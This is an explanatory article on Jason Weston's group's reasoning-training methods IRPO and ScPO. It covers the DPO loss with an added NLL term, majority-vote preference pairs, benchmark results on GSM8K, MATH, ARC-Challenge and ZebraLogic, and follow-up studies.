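# Jason Weston's work on Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization and Self-Consistency Preference Optimization

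## Why training on preferences had not improved reasoning

Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (IRPO) and Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO) are methods for training a large language model to solve reasoning problems, such as school mathematics and logic puzzles. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a simple rule sorts them into better and worse, and training makes the model more likely to write the better ones and less likely to write the worse ones. IRPO sorts solutions by whether they reach the known correct answer. ScPO works without known answers and sorts them by how many of the model's solutions to the same problem reach the same answer.

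*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced IRPO at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Richard Yuanzhe Pang, of Meta's research laboratory FAIR and New York University, led the work, with Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Jason Weston as joint senior authors. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ScPO. The paper came out in 2024 and appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. Archiki Prasad, of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and FAIR, led the group of nine, which also included Pang, Sukhbaatar and Weston.

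Weston is a research scientist at Meta and a visiting research professor at New York University, according to Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025), where Weston spoke that December. According to the talk's abstract, learning algorithms have traditionally adjusted a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, while the training data, the loss function and the algorithm itself stayed fixed. Weston argues that a fully intelligent system would improve all of these. IRPO is part of this effort; the abstract of a July 2024 talk, McGill NLP's *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models*, lists it among methods by which models "self-learn". More recently, Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, have prioritised collaboration between human researchers and AI over self-improvement.

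### Worked solutions, preference pairs and votes

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. If a program draws tokens at random according to those probabilities, repeated runs on the same problem give different texts. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it gives the same text every time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

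Pang and colleagues use an example from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. The problem is to find how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Models do poorly on such problems when they answer at once, and much better when they first write out the working (half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72). This working is the chain of thought. A response consists of one chain of thought followed by a final answer, and the gold answer is the correct answer in the dataset, here 72.

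The simplest way to teach a model to reason is to fine-tune it on worked solutions, written by people or by the model itself, so that it assigns a higher probability to each token of those solutions. The training data then contain only solutions to imitate. A preference pair holds more information because it consists of two responses to the same problem, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and training moves the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Developers had used preferences with great success to make models helpful, with larger gains than fine-tuning alone had brought.

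Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, involves no training. The user samples several responses to a problem and takes the most frequent final answer. If a model produces eight responses to the problem about Natalia, and five end in 72, two in 24 and one in 96, the vote goes to 72, with a vote share of five eighths. The usual reason for trusting the vote, which Prasad and colleagues give, is that a model's mistakes are often random, so the same wrong answer seldom appears several times. This assumption fails when a problem leads most of the samples to the same wrong answer.

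On GSM8K the assumption holds well enough for voting to raise scores substantially. Llama-2-70B-Chat, the Meta model with which Pang and colleagues began, solved 55.6% of the test problems with one greedy response each and 70.7% by a vote among 32 samples. For Prasad and colleagues' much smaller starting model, Llama-3 8B, a vote among eight raised the score from 41.2% to 51.8%. Voting requires eight or 32 responses per problem instead of one, and it doesn't improve the model itself. But the gains show that both models could already produce many correct answers that their greedy responses missed, and training on a model's own responses can use those answers.

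### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, meaning a second network that scores responses. Training lowers a number, the loss. For a problem $x$ with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{M_t(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{M_t(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

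$M_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$. $M_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, which in both IRPO and ScPO is a frozen copy of the model from before the current round of training. The logarithm of each fraction is therefore positive if the response has become more likely since the round began, negative if it has become less likely, and zero if its probability is unchanged. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly these changes affect the loss. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm in front turns values near 1 into a small loss and values near 0 into a large one.

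If we call the two logarithms $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-))$. It depends only on their difference, so shifting both by the same amount doesn't change it.

The loss can fall by the same amount whether the chosen response becomes more likely or less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K, a pair starts at a loss of 0.693 because both logarithms are zero. If training raises $\Delta^+$ to 10 and leaves $\Delta^-$ at zero, the loss falls to 0.313. If $\Delta^+$ instead drops to −20 and $\Delta^-$ to −30, the gap is again 10 and the loss is again 0.313, but the chosen response is now nearly half a billion times less likely than it was at the start.

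It matters whether the chosen response gains probability or only loses less than the rejected one, because at test time a model has to write a correct solution itself, token by token, without being given two to rank. When both responses in a pair lose probability, it goes to other texts, about which the pair contains no information. Pang and colleagues saw chosen responses lose probability in this way under plain DPO on GSM8K, so they added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

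### Why earlier methods gained little on reasoning

By early 2024 several groups were running preference training in rounds. In each round, the model writes responses, trains on pairs of responses, and then writes new ones for the next round. The methods differed mainly in where the preferences came from. SPIN, by Chen and colleagues, treated a human-written response as the chosen one and the model's own as the rejected one. It therefore needs a human response for every prompt, and it can't improve the model further once the model writes as well as those humans.

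*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, did without the human responses. The model writes new prompts, answers each one several times, scores its own answers, and is then trained with DPO on pairs made from those scores. Yuan, Pang, Sukhbaatar and Weston all worked on this paper and both later ones. Their slides open with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, followed by four candidate replies. One starts from gravity and another from the fact that people went to the moon. Some replies suit a small child better than others, and a model can often identify which, although no single reply is the correct one.

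The method worked well on such general instructions. On standard reasoning tasks, however, Pang and colleagues report that Self-Rewarding brought only modest gains, and that results across this family of methods ranged from moderate improvement to decline. Most of them had built Self-Rewarding, so they had little motive to understate its performance.

Both later papers attribute much of the problem to the judge. They cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024), which found that models are poor at judging whether their own solutions are correct. Checking a solution to a hard problem takes much the same competence as solving it, so a model that misreads a problem when solving it is likely to misread it again when judging the solution. If it judges a wrong solution to be the better one, that solution becomes the chosen example, and training makes the model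 more likely to produce it.

Methods that used a separate reward model, instead of having the model judge its own answers, also showed only modest gains on reasoning. Prasad and colleagues point out that even a reward model trained on reasoning tasks can fail on problems unlike those in its training data.

Bad labels were only part of the explanation, because the DPO loss also had a weakness. Pang and colleagues ran standard DPO on pairs of responses sorted by whether their answers matched the gold answer, which removed the risk of a judge's mistakes. Even so, it improved performance on competition mathematics little or not at all.

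Meanwhile, a separate line of work had improved reasoning without using preferences. The best known example is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. A few worked examples prompt the model to write a chain of thought for each of many questions. Where the final answer is wrong, the model tries again after being given the correct one. The model is then fine-tuned on every chain of thought that ended in the correct answer, and the cycle repeats. Using the known answer instead of a judge avoids the problem with Self-Rewarding. But STaR discards the wrong solutions, and with them the evidence of which mistakes the model tends to make. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone may even make wrong ones more likely, a side effect that Pang and colleagues later measured.

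A few methods came closer to combining the two lines of work. V-STaR used DPO to train a separate verifier that picks among finished solutions, but trained the model that wrote the solutions by fine-tuning alone. MAPO applied DPO to the reasoning model itself, but only to transfer reasoning across languages.

### One training loop, two ways of sorting

IRPO and ScPO share a loop that starts from a seed model, M0, and produces a new model each round (M1, M2 and so on).

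1. The current model writes several responses to every training problem: 20 or 30 in IRPO, and 8 or 16 in ScPO, which adds further samples on mathematics problems when it needs more variety.
2. A rule scores each response by its final answer. Neither method checks the steps of the chain of thought.
3. A high-scoring response and a low-scoring response to the same problem form a preference pair. If all the responses to a problem score alike, the problem ordinarily yields no useful pair.
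4. Training on the pairs, with the DPO loss and the NLL term together, turns the current model into the next one.
5. The new model writes fresh responses and the loop begins again. IRPO ran for three or four rounds and ScPO for two.

IRPO is simpler than Self-Rewarding. It uses a fixed set of problems, whereas Self-Rewarding has the model invent new ones, and it replaces the judge with a check of whether the final answer exactly matches the gold answer. ScPO does have the model write additional problems, but it also needs no judge, since it only counts how often the model's sampled solutions reach each answer.

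IRPO and ScPO score responses differently. In the example of Natalia's clips, five responses end in the correct answer, 72, two end in 24 and one ends in 96. IRPO takes the chosen response from the five correct ones and a rejected response from the other three. ScPO takes the chosen response from the same five, because 72 is the most common answer, and rejects the response ending in 96, because 96 is the least common. If five responses ended in 24 and only two in 72, IRPO would still choose a response ending in 72, but ScPO would choose one ending in 24 and train the model towards the mistake. ScPO can, however, use problems that come without answers. The methods are otherwise so similar that, as Prasad and colleagues note, the ScPO loss reduces to IRPO's when every problem has a gold answer.

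### The four benchmarks

Both papers report results on GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems and 1,300 test problems, and on MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Pang and colleagues also used ARC-Challenge, a test of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, usually with four options, so guessing gets about a quarter of them right. Prasad and colleagues also used ZebraLogic, which has 1,000 logic-grid puzzles where clues determine who lives in which house and with what features. No solutions to these puzzles are public.

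The two papers' scores cannot be compared directly. Pang and colleagues used Llama-2-70B-Chat, which has nearly nine times as many parameters as the Llama-3 8B model used by Prasad and colleagues. On MATH, Pang and colleagues also included four worked examples in the prompt, while Prasad and colleagues included none. The benchmarks also differ widely in difficulty. Before IRPO training, Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 77.8% on ARC-Challenge, 55.6% on GSM8K and 12.5% on MATH.

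Frontier models surpassed these scores long ago. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already scored 92.0% on GSM8K in 2023, according to a figure Pang and colleagues quote, which is higher than either method achieved with its own seed model. The results are useful for comparing training methods that start from the same model and the same problems.

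## Preferences built from known answers: Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The developers of IRPO tested it most thoroughly on GSM8K, where they ran four rounds starting from Llama-2-70B-Chat.

### One round on GSM8K

The prompt contains the problem, an instruction to reason step by step, and a fixed phrase to put before the final answer so that a program can find it. The current model generates 30 responses to each of about 7,500 training problems. Responses whose final answer matches the gold answer go into a winning set, and the rest go into a losing set.

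On a hard problem, all 30 responses may be wrong, which would leave the winning set empty. Pang and colleagues therefore add the human-written solution from GSM8K to the set. On the hardest problems, that solution is the only chosen response. The rejected responses always come from the model.

The program then pairs responses from the two sets in order, returning to the start of a set when it reaches the end, until it has ten pairs. Suppose the model solves a problem in four of its 30 attempts. Adding the human solution makes five winning responses, so the program uses each one twice and pairs them with ten different wrong responses. Problems with no wrong responses produce no pairs, and the program drops examples too long for the model's context window. About 55,000 to 60,000 of a possible 75,000 pairs remain.

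Training runs for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs each, with the model from the start of the round as the reference. The researchers held back 1,000 training examples to decide when to stop, then repeated the training with those examples included. The next round discards these pairs. For rounds three and four, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. They hoped this would still produce enough wrong responses, since the model now solved most of the problems.

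### The loss and the NLL term

IRPO adds the NLL term to the DPO loss. In the same notation as before, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log M_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

$|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the NLL term. The NLL term shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely. After trying values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2, the researchers used 1 in all their experiments.

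This is the formula in the NeurIPS version. In the first version, from April 2024, Pang and colleagues printed a ratio of two log-probabilities where the DPO loss has the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Training with the formula as printed would push the model the wrong way. For example, if the log-probability of the chosen response rises from −60 to −55, the printed ratio falls from 1 to 0.92 and the DPO part of the loss goes up. The GSM8K scores are identical in the two versions, so the mistake was almost certainly only in the printed formula. The first version also attached $\alpha$ to the DPO part, which makes no difference when $\alpha$ is 1.

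An example shows what the NLL term adds. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and the chosen response has 100 tokens. In one training run, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5, making it about 150 times less likely, and that of the rejected response falls by 25. In another run, the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 15. The gap widens by 20 in both runs, so the DPO loss is about 0.127 in both. The NLL term rises by 0.05 in the first run and falls by 0.05 in the second, so the total loss is 0.1 lower in the second run.

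The balance between the two parts shifts during training. At the start, the DPO part pushes up the log-probability of this chosen response with a strength of 0.05, against a constant 0.01 from the NLL term. By the time the gap reaches 20, the DPO push has dropped to 0.012, and the NLL term soon overtakes it. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, warn that with the same $\beta$ and $\alpha$ the NLL term outweighs the DPO part at least tenfold, so the model may overfit and drift away from the reference. However, their formula doesn't divide the NLL term by the length of the response. IRPO does, so the imbalance arises only late in training and is smaller for longer responses.

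Pang and colleagues tracked these log-probabilities during training. On GSM8K, DPO alone made the chosen responses less likely, and the drop was steeper if the model had first been fine-tuned on them. Adding the NLL term made them more likely. The gap between chosen and rejected responses kept growing in every run, so DPO alone was still doing what it is designed to do. On MATH and ARC-Challenge, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses barely rose under DPO alone but rose clearly with the NLL term.

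### Why DPO can lower the chosen response

The DPO loss also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, so a fall in that probability needs an explanation. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name likelihood displacement to this effect, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls as the loss falls. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), it also occurs on test data.

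Because all responses come from the same network, an update that makes the rejected response less likely also affects texts that the network represents similarly, which may include the chosen response. Razin and colleagues derived this effect for a simplified model of training, then showed it in an experiment with one prompt and one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Training moves the model along the difference between its vectors for the two words. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and what remains can point towards words with the opposite meaning.

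The same thing happened with realistic data. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and DPO reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an NLL term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses worked better still.

A correct and an incorrect solution to the same GSM8K problem often share most of their steps, but shared wording is weak evidence that displacement occurs there too. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits separating two responses did not predict displacement, whereas a similarity score computed from the network's internal vectors did.

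Cho and colleagues find another cause in the DPO loss itself. Driving the probability of the rejected response towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen one. Because the loss uses logarithms, small reductions in an already small probability have a large effect. The NLL term counters this. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) describes it as an anchor on the chosen response while DPO widens the gap between the two responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses the same problem with a different term that preserves probability mass, which improved results on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following.

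### Results with Llama-2-70B-Chat

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. All rows use greedy decoding except the two with voting.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Seed model, vote among 32 | 70.7 | 18.8 | 82.9 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 63.5 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
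| DPO alone | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO alone, after fine-tuning on chosen responses | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| IRPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| IRPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| IRPO, round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| IRPO, round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |
| IRPO, last round, vote among 32 | 88.7 | 29.1 | 87.9 |

On GSM8K, the first round of IRPO scored 11.3 points higher than DPO alone. Both used the same pairs, so the difference is due to the NLL term. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which amounts to one round of STaR, scored 7.9 points below IRPO, so the rejected responses matter too. A possible reason is that when Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on chosen responses only, the log-probabilities showed that the rejected ones became nearly as likely, although the model never trained on them. Fine-tuning first and then running DPO scored only 60.3%, so it did not replace the NLL term.

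The results on the other two benchmarks, MATH and ARC-Challenge, are harder to explain. DPO alone either didn't improve the model on MATH or made it worse, yet on ARC-Challenge it came within about a point of IRPO's first round. DPO alone barely raised the probability of the chosen responses on either benchmark, so that probability can't explain the difference. The NLL term may do more than keep the probability of the chosen responses from falling.

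After one round, a single greedy response from the trained model was right more often on GSM8K than a vote among 32 responses from the seed model. IRPO also matched or nearly matched two other models built on Llama-2-70B, WizardMath (81.6%) and MetaMath (82.3%), which used additional training data.

The researchers ran each experiment only once because training a 70-billion-parameter model is expensive. The gaps between methods on GSM8K are too large to be due to chance, but the fourth round's gain of 0.5 points, or about seven test problems, could be.

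The four rounds on GSM8K added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The researchers take the decline as a sign of an upper limit, especially since every round reuses the same problems. On ARC-Challenge, the model was clearly running out of mistakes to learn from, and the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. Gains on MATH also shrank, from 5.2 points to 2.2 and then 0.9, but a shortage of mistakes can't be the reason, since each round had about 75,000 pairs and the final model still failed four fifths of the test problems.

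A second round, using responses from the improved model, raised accuracy more than adding responses from the original model to the first round. On GSM8K, two ordinary rounds reached 78.0%, while a single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

IRPO works only where a program can check the answer. Numerical answers to grade-school math problems are easy to check, but many tasks have no single best answer, and Pang and colleagues leave open how well the method would work on them.

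The method compares only a response's final answer with the gold answer, so it doesn't check the reasoning. This problem is most acute on ARC-Challenge, where a model guessing at random among four options would get seven or eight of its 30 responses right. Any of these could become a chosen response, however poor its reasoning. The researchers acknowledge this noise but reply that accuracy still improved. That result shows that the method tolerates the noise, but it is weak evidence that the reasoning became sounder, because the test also checks only the final answer.

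Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), a later team that included Weston, were more cautious. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, they removed multiple-choice questions from their training data because these encourage a model to pick an option without a useful rationale. They also removed proofs, which answer matching cannot check, and replaced exact matching with software that recognises 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer.

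In *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) criticise IRPO and ScPO for building pairs from final answers alone. In their example, Maria gets 15% off the $264 she spends on DVDs in two shops. Two responses correctly calculate the discount as $39.60, and two get $45. One correct and one incorrect response begin with "Maria bought", and the other two begin with "At Store A". IRPO ignores such differences when it pairs correct and incorrect responses, so a pair may differ in style as well as in the calculation. Yang and colleagues instead match each wrong response with the correct one whose shared tokens have the most similar probabilities. In the example, this pairs responses of the same style, so they differ mainly in the discount.

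With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the seed model, two rounds of IRPO raised the GSM8K score from 71.3% to 81.1%. Two rounds of the new method raised it to 82.8%, a modest gain over IRPO, and took about 15% more computing time. The new method still uses the gold answer to decide which responses are correct, so a lucky guess can still be chosen. It also deliberately pairs similar responses, while Razin and colleagues recommend pairing clearly distinct ones.

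The same experiments show that IRPO's benefits depend on the seed model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 92.3% on GSM8K both before training and after two rounds. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 30.8% to 30.6%. The NLL term also made little difference. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on IRPO's pairs with DPO alone, it scored 81.7% on GSM8K, slightly more than with the term. Their settings differed from the original ones in several ways, including a $\beta$ of 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the result doesn't contradict the 11-point effect on Llama-2, but it does mean that the effect is not general.

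### Later use and more frequent updates

Meta adopted the NLL term within months. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), citing Pang and colleagues, adds it to DPO with a weight of 0.2 to preserve the format of responses and keep the probability of chosen responses from falling. Meta used it on preference data that covered general conversation and code as well as reasoning. *Atla Selene Mini* (January 2025), which presents an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' output, uses a loss of the same form with a weight of 1.

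For mathematics, the Llama 3 team checked intermediate steps as well as final answers, training reward models to filter out solutions with wrong steps. Its work on code also supports IRPO's use of an outside check. Training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own code did not help and sometimes made it worse, so the team added feedback from running the programs.

In their conference slides, Pang and colleagues listed as a next step using more rounds, moving towards training on responses from the current model. Lanchantin and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and competition-style mathematics problems. They varied how often the model that generates the responses is updated to the latest weights. It is never updated in offline training and is updated after every step in online training. IRPO falls between the two, with new responses generated only after as many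 as 5,000 steps.

On MATH-500, the seed model scored 47.4% and offline DPO scored 53.7%. Updating every 100 steps gave 58.9%, every ten steps 57.2%, and every step 58.7%. With standard errors of a little over one point, these three results are practically the same. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with the average of a group, scored 58.1%. Frequent updates brought a clear gain over offline DPO, but updating at every step was unnecessary. Less frequent updates also make it practical for many machines to generate responses in parallel between updates.

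Online training also required updating the reference model. When it stayed fixed, responses became drastically shorter and performance fell. IRPO replaces its reference model at the start of each round. The NLL term did not help in the online and partly online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the chosen responses losing little probability during training, which left little for the term to correct.

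## Preferences built from the model's agreement with itself: Self-Consistency Preference Optimization

IRPO can train only on problems that someone has already solved. This takes a lot of work for multi-step problems, because writing or checking a gold answer means working through the whole solution. ScPO keeps IRPO's rounds and most of its loss, but replaces the gold answer with the most common answer among the model's own responses.

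### One round on mathematics problems

Prasad and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-3 8B rather than the instruction-tuned version. Meta may already have trained the instruction-tuned version on the gold answers to GSM8K and MATH, which would spoil a test of learning without them.

The current model generates eight responses to each training problem at a temperature of 0.7, and a program counts how many responses give each final answer. The program picks the chosen response at random from those with the most common answer, and the rejected response at random from those with the least common answer. Each problem therefore yields at most one pair, whereas IRPO built ten per problem on GSM8K.

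If the most common answer has too few votes, the program drops the problem. In the first round the threshold is half the votes, or four out of eight. A model's answers become more consistent after a round of training, so the researchers raised the threshold for the second round to 70% on GSM8K (six votes) and 60% on MATH (five votes).

ScPO also trains on new problems, which a language model writes without answers, modeling each on four problems from the training set. Some of these problems make no sense or cannot be solved, but responses to them tend to give many different answers, so the threshold removes them. Some earlier methods had the model write a correct answer for each new problem, which restricted them to problems it could already answer reliably.

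The votes come from the model as it was at the start of the round, and they stay fixed while it trains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a reason to keep them fixed. In its reinforcement-learning experiments, training stayed stable when majority answers were computed once from a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Recomputing them as the model changed gave no better performance and could lead the model to favour agreement over correctness.

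### Weighting each pair by its votes

Five votes out of eight are weaker evidence for an answer than eight out of eight, so ScPO gives each pair a weight. If $V(y)$ is the number of votes for the final answer of response $y$, and $k$ is the number of responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}} = w(x)\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log M_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}\right), \qquad w(x) = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

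The expression in the large brackets is the IRPO loss, including the NLL term. Prasad and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, as in IRPO, and $\beta$ to 0.5.

In the example of Natalia's clips, 72 has five votes, 24 has two and 96 has one. The top answer passes the threshold of four, and the pair has a weight of (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. Votes of seven and one would give a weight of 0.75. If two answers had four votes each, the weight would be zero and the pair would have no effect. With votes of 3, 2, 2 and 1, no answer reaches four and the program drops the problem.

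When all eight responses end in the same answer, none can serve as the rejected response in a preference pair. The researchers therefore sample eight more at a higher temperature, 1.2. This matters more in the second round, when unanimous votes are more common.

The weight does not depend on whether the winning answer is correct. If the answer with five votes were wrong, the pair would still have a weight of 0.5, and the model would learn the mistake. If a wrong answer won by seven votes to one, the weight would be 0.75.

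### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Prasad and colleagues compared ScPO with three other ways of training the same model. The first was IRPO with gold answers. The second was a variant of IRPO that paired the responses scored highest and lowest by ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters. The third, published by Huang and colleagues in 2023, fine-tunes the model only on responses with the majority answer.

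The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one greedy response after two rounds. The researchers repeated the experiments with Llama-3.1 8B, the next version of the seed model. The last row shows a version of ScPO that also uses gold answers.

| Method | GSM8K, Llama-3 | MATH, Llama-3 | GSM8K, Llama-3.1 | MATH, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 41.17 | 14.46 | 43.14 | 15.70 |
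| IRPO with a reward model | 50.11 | 18.08 | 60.04 | 20.74 |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 56.71 | 16.96 | 52.39 | 15.94 |
| ScPO | 63.91 | 19.72 | 64.22 | 23.20 |
| IRPO with gold answers | 64.29 | 20.32 | 65.50 | 22.86 |
| ScPO with gold answers added | 66.64 | 20.48 | 68.46 | 24.36 |

With Llama-3, ScPO scored 0.4 points lower than IRPO on GSM8K, a difference of about five test problems, and 0.6 points lower on MATH. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. With Llama-3.1, IRPO scored 1.3 points higher on GSM8K, and ScPO scored slightly higher on MATH.

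Training on gold answers had a clearer advantage when the final answer was chosen by a vote among eight responses. With Llama-3, IRPO scored 72.6% on GSM8K to ScPO's 71.1%, and 26.9% on MATH to ScPO's 24.6%. The paper puts both gaps below two points, but its figures for MATH differ by 2.3. With Llama-3.1, IRPO led on GSM8K by 4.5 points, 79.6% to 75.1%. Voting probably adds less to ScPO because ScPO already trains single responses to match the majority.

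Two rounds of ScPO raised the GSM8K score by 22.74 points, with 19.9 from the first round and 2.9 from the second, though one passage in the paper attributes the whole gain to a single round. IRPO's gains on Llama-3 were similar, at 20.2 and 2.9 points. A third round of ScPO added only 0.3 points on GSM8K and almost nothing on MATH. Even so, one greedy response from the trained model was right more often than a vote among eight responses from the seed model. The vote scored 51.8% in the main results and 58.8% in the appendix.

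ArmoRM's training had included the GSM8K and MATH training problems, so it should have done well on these benchmarks. On MATH, it led ScPO by 18.1% to 17.4% after one round, but its second round added nothing, while ScPO's added 2.4 points.

MATH also shows why ScPO needs new problems. In the first round, Llama-3 gave a clear majority answer to only about 600 of the 6,700 training problems, while IRPO could build pairs for 2,700. Newly written problems gave ScPO another 1,200 pairs that round, and they supplied about two thirds of its MATH training pairs in both rounds.

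Yang and colleagues later ran both methods on four instruction-tuned models and also found that they performed similarly. On GSM8K, two rounds of ScPO took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 81.6%, half a point higher than IRPO. Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, went from 84.3% to 87.6% with ScPO and 87.7% with IRPO. Two Qwen2.5 models that already scored above 92% barely changed with either method. On MATH-500, ScPO beat IRPO on three of the four models, by at most ten of the 500 problems. These results are independent, but they come from the kind of model that Prasad and colleagues had avoided, which may already have learned from gold answers.

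### Adding gold answers where they exist

Developers often have gold answers for only some problems. In the semi-supervised version of ScPO, a problem with a gold answer yields a pair of one correct and one incorrect response with a weight of 1, as in IRPO. For problems without one, voting still determines the pair, and the vote counts determine its weight.

Prasad and colleagues used gold answers for the original training problems and votes for the new ones. With Llama-3, this version beat IRPO by 2.4 points on GSM8K. On MATH, its lead was 1.2 points after one round and 0.2 after two. With Llama-3.1, its leads after two rounds were 3.0 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH.

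This version also had more training data than IRPO. In the second round on GSM8K with Llama-3, it trained on 5,700 pairs with gold answers and 4,500 pairs from new problems, while IRPO had only the first 5,700. The comparison therefore shows that voting makes unlabelled problems useful to a developer who already has labelled ones, but not that votes are better than gold answers on the same problems.

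### How much the weights and the threshold matter

To measure the effect of the weights, Prasad and colleagues trained on the same pairs with every weight set to 1. On GSM8K, greedy accuracy was 58.5% without the weights and 61.0% with them after one round, and 62.6% and 63.9% after two. On MATH, it was 15.9% and 17.4% after one round, and 18.7% and 19.7% after two. The weighted loss did better in all four comparisons, though some of the gaps are small. The paper states that weighting was better in every case, but after two rounds on MATH, a vote among eight answers scored 25.6% without the weights and 24.6% with them.

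The unweighted runs also help explain why ScPO did better than fine-tuning on majority answers. On GSM8K, ScPO led that method by 7.2 points after two rounds, and it would still have led by 5.9 without the weights. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from training against rejected responses. Yang and colleagues found an even smaller difference when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ScPO's pairs with plain DPO, which omits both the weights and the NLL term. The model scored 81.3% on GSM8K instead of 81.6%.

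The threshold had a larger effect. Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 for one round on MATH with four thresholds and used the gold answers to check the quality of the resulting pairs. The margin in the table is the accuracy of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones.

| Threshold | Votes needed out of 8 | Margin (points) | Training pairs | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
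| 10% | 1 | 18 | 6,700 | 15.44 |
| 30% | 3 | 44 | 2,400 | 16.34 |
| 50% | 4 | 57 | 1,800 | 17.36 |
| 70% | 6 | 68 | 700 | 14.76 |

With a threshold of one vote, every problem passes, and many pairs contain two wrong answers or reject the correct one. Raising the threshold to four votes removed nearly three quarters of the pairs and still improved the model. At six votes the pairs were even more reliable, but the model hardly improved on the seed model's 14.46%. The researchers suspect that the 700 remaining pairs were too few and too similar. A strict threshold also keeps mainly problems that the model already solves most of the time, so it may learn less from them.

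### Logic puzzles

ZebraLogic was a natural test for ScPO because the solutions to its puzzles are not public. A model answers by filling in a table with one row for each house and one column for each feature, such as the occupant's name or favourite drink. Hugging Face's *ZebraLogic* (2024) describes 40 puzzles of each size, from two houses and two features to six of each. Its author needed about 15 seconds for the smallest puzzles and 10 to 15 minutes for those with four houses and four features.

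Two responses count as agreeing only if their whole tables match. A puzzle with three houses and three features has 216 possible tables, and one with six of each has more than 10<sup>17</sup>, so two wrong responses to a large puzzle will rarely match by chance. Because matches of any kind are also rare, Prasad and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each puzzle and required only two to match in the first round, then eight in the second. The threshold of two is less reliable on the smallest puzzles, which have only four possible tables, so some of the 16 responses are bound to match.

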